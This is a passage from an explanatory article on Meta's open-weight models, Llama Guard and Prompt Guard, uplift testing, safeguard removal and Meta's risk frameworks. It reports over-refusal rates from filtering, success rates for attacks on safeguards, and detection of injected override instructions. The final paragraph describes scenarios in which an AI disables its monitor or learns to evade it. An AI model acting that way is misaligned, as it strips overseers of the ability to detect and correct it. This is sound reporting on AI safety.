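Muse Spark Open is harder to dismiss as a token gesture. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced it on 15 October. The model has 816 billion weights, about twice as many as the 405B. Meta doesn't say in the post which version of Muse Spark the model derives from, but the file name of the post's main image includes "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights", and Meta had promised in August to release an open version of 1.2 within weeks.

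The model can run on two linked Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 16 bits each, its weights would take up about 1,630 gigabytes, so the setup must use a version compressed to no more than about 10 bits per weight. The model uses only 42 billion of its weights for each fragment of text, which keeps it reasonably fast. Meta tested it on changes to an iPhone app and on video editing, running it entirely on the two machines. This is the private, local use Srinivasan described, but with a far more capable model and much more expensive hardware than a phone.

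Its licence is tighter than Glimmer's. Meta describes the commercial terms as limited and says they let "many developers" use the model for free, so some presumably have to pay or ask permission. By December, Raschka considered Amazon's Ergo the best American open-weight model, so the claim in the title was soon out of date.

Meta's strongest known Muse model is still available only as a service. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (Meta, 2026) offered it through the company's API and its coding tool, Muse Code. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights, and no later release is known. Constantin also noted that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk. Meta may therefore gain little legal relief in Europe by opening its most capable models.

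### The reasons Meta gave

In 2025 Zuckerberg gave safety as the reason for holding some models back. By August 2026 he was more worried about a few companies or governments controlling AI than about any of the specific risks others were discussing, he told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026). In *The Future is for Everyone*, he described "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He also argued that slowing American releases by even a month could help foreign competitors. Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether models met them.

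Axios reported that Meta was resuming some open releases now that its new labs were running. This suggests that the long gap was partly due to rebuilding, not only safety. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, also saw a possible commercial motive, because Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic and openness would set the company apart.

### What became of Llama

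No closed Llama model is known, so Srinivasan's statement has held up in its narrowest sense. But Llama 4 has no known successor. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page still lists Llama 3 and Llama 4 beside the Muse models, while The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* said in August 2026 that Llama appeared to be heading towards retirement. The hobbyist in Srinivasan's example can keep the old weights, but had to wait more than a year for another open model from Meta and then switch to a different model family.

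On 9 July 2026, Meta turned the Llama API into the Meta Model API. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports in *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026) that Meta also removed the clause barring platforms with more than 700 million monthly users. Meta's promise not to train on customers' data now has an exception. Vercel lists a much cheaper tier of Muse Spark 1.2 for customers who let Meta train on their inputs and outputs.

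Hosting services have also begun to drop the 405B. Databricks set 15 February 2026 as the date for retiring it from its pay-per-token service and recommended OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS 120B as a replacement. Customers of that service had to change models or find another host, while anyone with a copy of the 405B and the hardware to run it could keep using it.

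## His account of safety and the evidence on it

Srinivasan's known remarks on AI safety at Meta all come from The TED AI Show. When the interviewer asked how Meta prevented misuse of Llama, he gave three principles. The first was that developers should have the choice and control "to do the right thing". The second was that safety is a problem for the whole system, not only the model. The third was that safety work should run from the first plans for a model through to finished products, because a company can't add safety at the end.

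Srinivasan thought Meta's most critical choice was probably to treat safety as a property of the whole system rather than of the model alone. He argued that putting all the safety into the model would be very difficult and would make it less flexible for developers. Meta therefore trains some safety into the model and gives developers separate filters, called Llama Guard. As an example, he said that a tutoring app and a dating app for college students need different limits and a different tone.

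This was company policy as much as personal opinion. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (July 2024) describes Llama as part of a broader system that "puts the developer in the driver seat". The approach probably predates his return, since Meta launched the first Llama Guard in December 2023, a month after he rejoined the company.

### How Llama Guard works

Llama Guard is itself a language model, but Meta trained it to classify text instead of holding a conversation. Llama Guard 3, which came out with Llama 3.1, has 8 billion weights and can check a conversation at two points:

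1. It reads the user's request and labels it safe or unsafe. If the request is unsafe, the app can refuse it.
2. If the request passes, the main model writes a response, and Llama Guard checks that before the user sees it.

When the filter finds a problem, it also names the category. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists thirteen types of hazard, including hate, privacy, sexual content and self-harm, and one more for the abuse of tools that run code. Developers can choose which categories to enforce. A tutoring app could block sexual content, for example, while a dating app allowed it. But the filter can't give either app the right tone, which has to come from the main model's instructions or from fine-tuning.

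Meta measured how Llama Guard changed the 405B's behaviour on English prompts:

| What Llama Guard checks | Responses that break the safety rules | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Requests only | −76% | +95% |
| Responses only | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

These are relative changes. If the model had wrongly refused 4% of harmless requests, checking both requests and responses would raise that to about 8%. Checking only the responses stopped almost as many violations as checking only the requests, with far fewer extra refusals. The filter was weaker in other languages, and in Italian, checking both cut violations by only 48%. Meta used internal benchmarks to measure safety, so outsiders can't reproduce the results.

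Meta also released Prompt Guard, a much smaller model that looks for attempts to override an app's instructions. In Meta's tests it caught 97.5% of such attempts in a dataset unlike its training data, but only 71.4% of instructions hidden in outside material that the app reads, such as web pages. Prompt Guard filled a gap that the programmer Simon Willison had noticed in the 2023 launch, when he complained in *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) that Meta's guide mentioned these hidden instructions only once, and incorrectly. In April 2025 Meta released new versions of both filters. According to NVIDIA, Llama Guard 4 checks images as well as text.

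Srinivasan thought this approach was possible only with an open model, but a developer can also put a text filter around a closed model.

### Who keeps the filter on

The main objection to system-level safety is that a filter protects people only if whoever runs the model keeps it on. Meta can do that in its own products, as can cloud companies for their customers. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), its report on Llama 3's cyber risks, Meta recommended that hosts use Llama Guard to identify, log and block requests for help with attacks. But people who run their own copy can leave the filter out and remove the safeguards Meta trained into the weights.

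Meta can't recall a model after releasing its weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, websites can stop offering a dangerous model, which is a significant barrier for casual users, but determined users can still find a copy elsewhere.

Srinivasan's approach works much better against carelessness than against malice. A small company with no safety staff gets a free filter that it can adapt. The filter also helps after fine-tuning, which Srinivasan encouraged. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A separate filter still works because the fine-tuning doesn't change it, but a malicious user won't install one. The interviewer had asked about misuse, and Srinivasan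 answered mostly about developers who want to behave well.

Safeguards on closed models are imperfect. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. But the provider of a closed model can watch for repeated attempts and fix a weakness for every user at once, whereas after an open release each developer has to choose to install the fix.

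### Meta's tests of Llama 3

If Llama can't help anyone do serious harm, it matters much less that people can remove its safeguards. Meta tested this before releasing the 405B by measuring "uplift", which is how much more a model enables people to do than they could with the internet alone.

To test whether the 405B model helped people carry out cyberattacks, Meta recruited 62 employee volunteers, half of them experts in offensive security and half novices. Each attempted a simulated hacking challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with both the internet and the model. Neither group did significantly better with the model.

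That is reassuring, but with only 31 people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Everyone also used Llama in the second challenge, so practice, tiredness or a slightly harder task could have distorted the comparison.

Meta also tested whether Llama could carry out a ransomware attack by itself. The 70B model tried to break into a vulnerable computer in 20 runs and the 405B in 23. Both were good at finding the services running on it, but neither got in. In a separate test of deceptive messages, the 70B succeeded in 24% of attempts and the 405B in 14%. Llama 3 70B played both the victim and the judge, so these figures may not apply to human victims.

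Pairs of people with either no formal training or a moderate amount spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of scientific papers and tools for running code. Experts scored the plans on criteria including accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. The pairs with Llama did not score significantly higher, either overall or when Meta separated the results by model or type of weapon. Meta concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

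This study had a more careful design than the cyber study because it included a separate control group. But Meta didn't publish the number of participants, so readers can't tell how small an effect it could have detected. The study also tested written plans, not laboratory work, which might be harder or easier for a model to help with.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, made the more basic objection that it could find no evidence Meta had tested the model with its safeguards removed, although anyone who downloaded the weights could use it that way. The group wrote that Meta had "essentially run a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". If the model had refused some of the participants' requests, the study would have understated how much the model could help an attacker.

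The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the same objection in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, but he was more than 99% confident that the 405B was safe enough to release, based on experience with other models of similar ability. He worried that Meta would later use the same kind of test on a dangerous model and miss the danger.

He also quoted an exchange between Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade AI and Joshua Saxe of Meta. Ladish had warned that people could cheaply strip the safeguards from Llama 3. Saxe said he respected the concern and pointed to Meta's published cyber tests and new protection tools. Saxe was replying to Ladish, not the Center, and he did not say whether Meta had tested a version without safeguards. Meta's announcement of the safety work, *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), doesn't settle the question either.

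### What later evidence adds

Meta's reassuring results apply to models from 2024. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on biology problems relevant to weapons. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets that allowed the comparison, they also beat experts who had only the internet. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

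This doesn't show that Meta's 2024 result was wrong, because Zhang and colleagues used several models and set different tasks, all on a computer. But it does mean nobody can rely on that result when deciding whether to release a stronger model. Anthropic came to a similar view of its own models in 2025. It could no longer confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4, its most advanced model, would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons, so it added protections as a precaution. A company that publishes weights can't rely on such protections, because users can remove them.

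The lag between open-weight and closed models also leaves little time to prepare. A British government institute put it at four to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

There is good evidence that people remove the safeguards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, from the European think tank CFG, reports that altered versions of advanced open models are widely available. Their availability doesn't measure harmful use, since some people want such models for research or for fiction that the original would refuse to write. Tse and colleagues note that developers can't see what people do with downloaded weights, so a lack of reports would not prove that misuse is rare. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, calls for tools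 that can trace harmful models to their origin, because prevention alone won't be enough.

Open weights also have real benefits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says they help speakers of neglected languages and researchers who couldn't afford to train a model. Tse and colleagues add that security teams can run the models on their own systems to look for weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report* accepts that these benefits may outweigh the risks for models too weak to be dangerous.

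For stronger models, the report discusses marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. On this measure, Llama 3.1 may well have added little. But if every developer compares its model with the last one, many small increases can add up to a large one.

According to the report, removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective at preventing malicious fine-tuning as defences added later, though the model may also lose some useful knowledge. This finding supports Srinivasan's view that safety should start at the planning stage, but counts against leaving much of it to filters. Only the developer can remove the material, and only before training, so some of the most durable protection for open weights has to be in the model itself.

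### When Meta would withhold a model

In February 2025, four months after the interview, Meta (2025) published its *Frontier AI Framework*, which set out when it would hold back a model. It covered catastrophic harm from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. Meta replaced it in April 2026 with the framework it describes in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which uses the same three levels of risk:

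| Risk level | 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development if Meta can't reduce the risk | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are acceptable |
| High | Do not release; try to reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
| Moderate | Release | Deploy |

Under the 2025 framework, a model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" an attack, meaning that the attack would not happen without that particular model. The Center for AI Policy objected in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* that it was unclear whether a model would count if another model, or a small group of human experts, could provide the same help.

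The objection matters more for stopping development than for withholding weights. Meta said it would withhold any model that gave "significant uplift" towards an attack, even if the attack did not depend on the model. But Meta did not define significant uplift numerically, so senior managers would have to judge it. The framework also covered only harms that people could not already cause "with existing tools and resources". Once a rival had released a dangerous model, Meta could have argued that the danger was no longer new.

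The 2026 version closes that gap by comparing a model with what people could do without any general-purpose AI. It also largely replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", a standard that is easier to meet, although the older phrase remains in part of the definition of critical risk.

It also addresses the 2024 criticism. Meta now says it typically assesses risk on a version without safeguards. It says that before releasing weights, it will also train the model further on dangerous subjects to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it, and will assume that attackers can retrain the model. OpenAI had already reported tests of this kind for its open-weight models in August 2025.

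Some of the new thresholds are specific. For two of its three cyber risks, Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the risk high until the model has taken harder, more realistic tests.

Applied strictly, these rules would make it very hard for Meta to publish the weights of a high-risk model, because its safeguards would have to withstand people who can retrain it, and no known safeguard does so reliably. Meta still judges for itself whether the safeguards are adequate. The company said in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that it had tested its closed model Muse Spark with and without protections. Srinivasan is not known to have commented on either framework.

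### Regulation and trust in Meta

The interviewer asked Srinivasan whether open source was partly a way to stay ahead of regulators, since nobody controls the copies. He replied that "in some ways, it's actually the opposite". He said that governments that want a national language model come to Meta for advice, which lets Meta educate policymakers and explain why the technology should stay open.

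This shows how openness gives Meta access to governments, but not how it helps governments oversee AI. A regulator can order a company to change a model it hosts, but can't easily enforce changes to thousands of private copies. It may also be unclear whom to hold responsible if one person trains a model, another alters it and a third uses it to cause harm. Srinivasan could have made the better argument that governments can test open weights themselves without the developer's permission.

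An interviewer asked Srinivasan why people should trust Meta with AI after accusations that it had influenced elections, misused personal data and spread misinformation. He said that Meta had made "our fair share of mistakes" but had worked through them, and that people would trust products that gave them choice and control. He added that because Llama was open, the community could see how Meta was building and deploying it, which should help restore trust.

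With the weights, outsiders can test a model for bias and security flaws, check many of Meta's claims about its abilities, and study its internal calculations, which an API usually hides.

Meta releases Llama without its training code or data, and researchers can't tell from the weights whether Meta had permission to use that data or what it decided to leave out. They also can't tell how Meta uses Llama in its own products. Srinivasan had said earlier in the interview that Meta's product teams deploy customised versions of Llama in the Meta AI assistant, so a researcher who downloads Llama is not examining the exact system that people use on WhatsApp or Instagram.

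The accusations against Meta were mostly about how it handles data and what its products promote, and inspecting every weight in Llama would reveal almost nothing about either.

### Models that plan and act

At the end of the interview, Srinivasan described what excited him about the next decade. He expected models to understand every medium people use, to reason and plan as people do, and eventually to act on their behalf. For example, a model might buy concert tickets for his daughter. Later models might act in the physical world.

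When asked what kept him up at night, Srinivasan said he wanted people to develop this technology with "the right set of guardrails" and in step with human needs, and that he felt responsible because his team was bringing it to the world. He didn't describe any specific dangers, such as weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or models that escape human control, and the interviewer didn't ask about them directly. Meta had published its tests for weapons and cyberattacks three months earlier, so the company was clearly considering those risks.

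Loss of control is a weaker argument against open weights than misuse. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes loss of control more likely, and Meta says the probability may be similar for any kind of deployment, including internal use.

Srinivasan's system-level approach to safety relies on filters and other checks outside the model, which work best if the model isn't trying to get around them. Meta's 2026 framework includes two scenarios in which it does try. In one, an AI system disables or corrupts the software that monitors it. In the other, it works out what the monitor is looking for and changes its behaviour to avoid detection. A model that can plan and act as well as Srinivasan hoped would be better at both.
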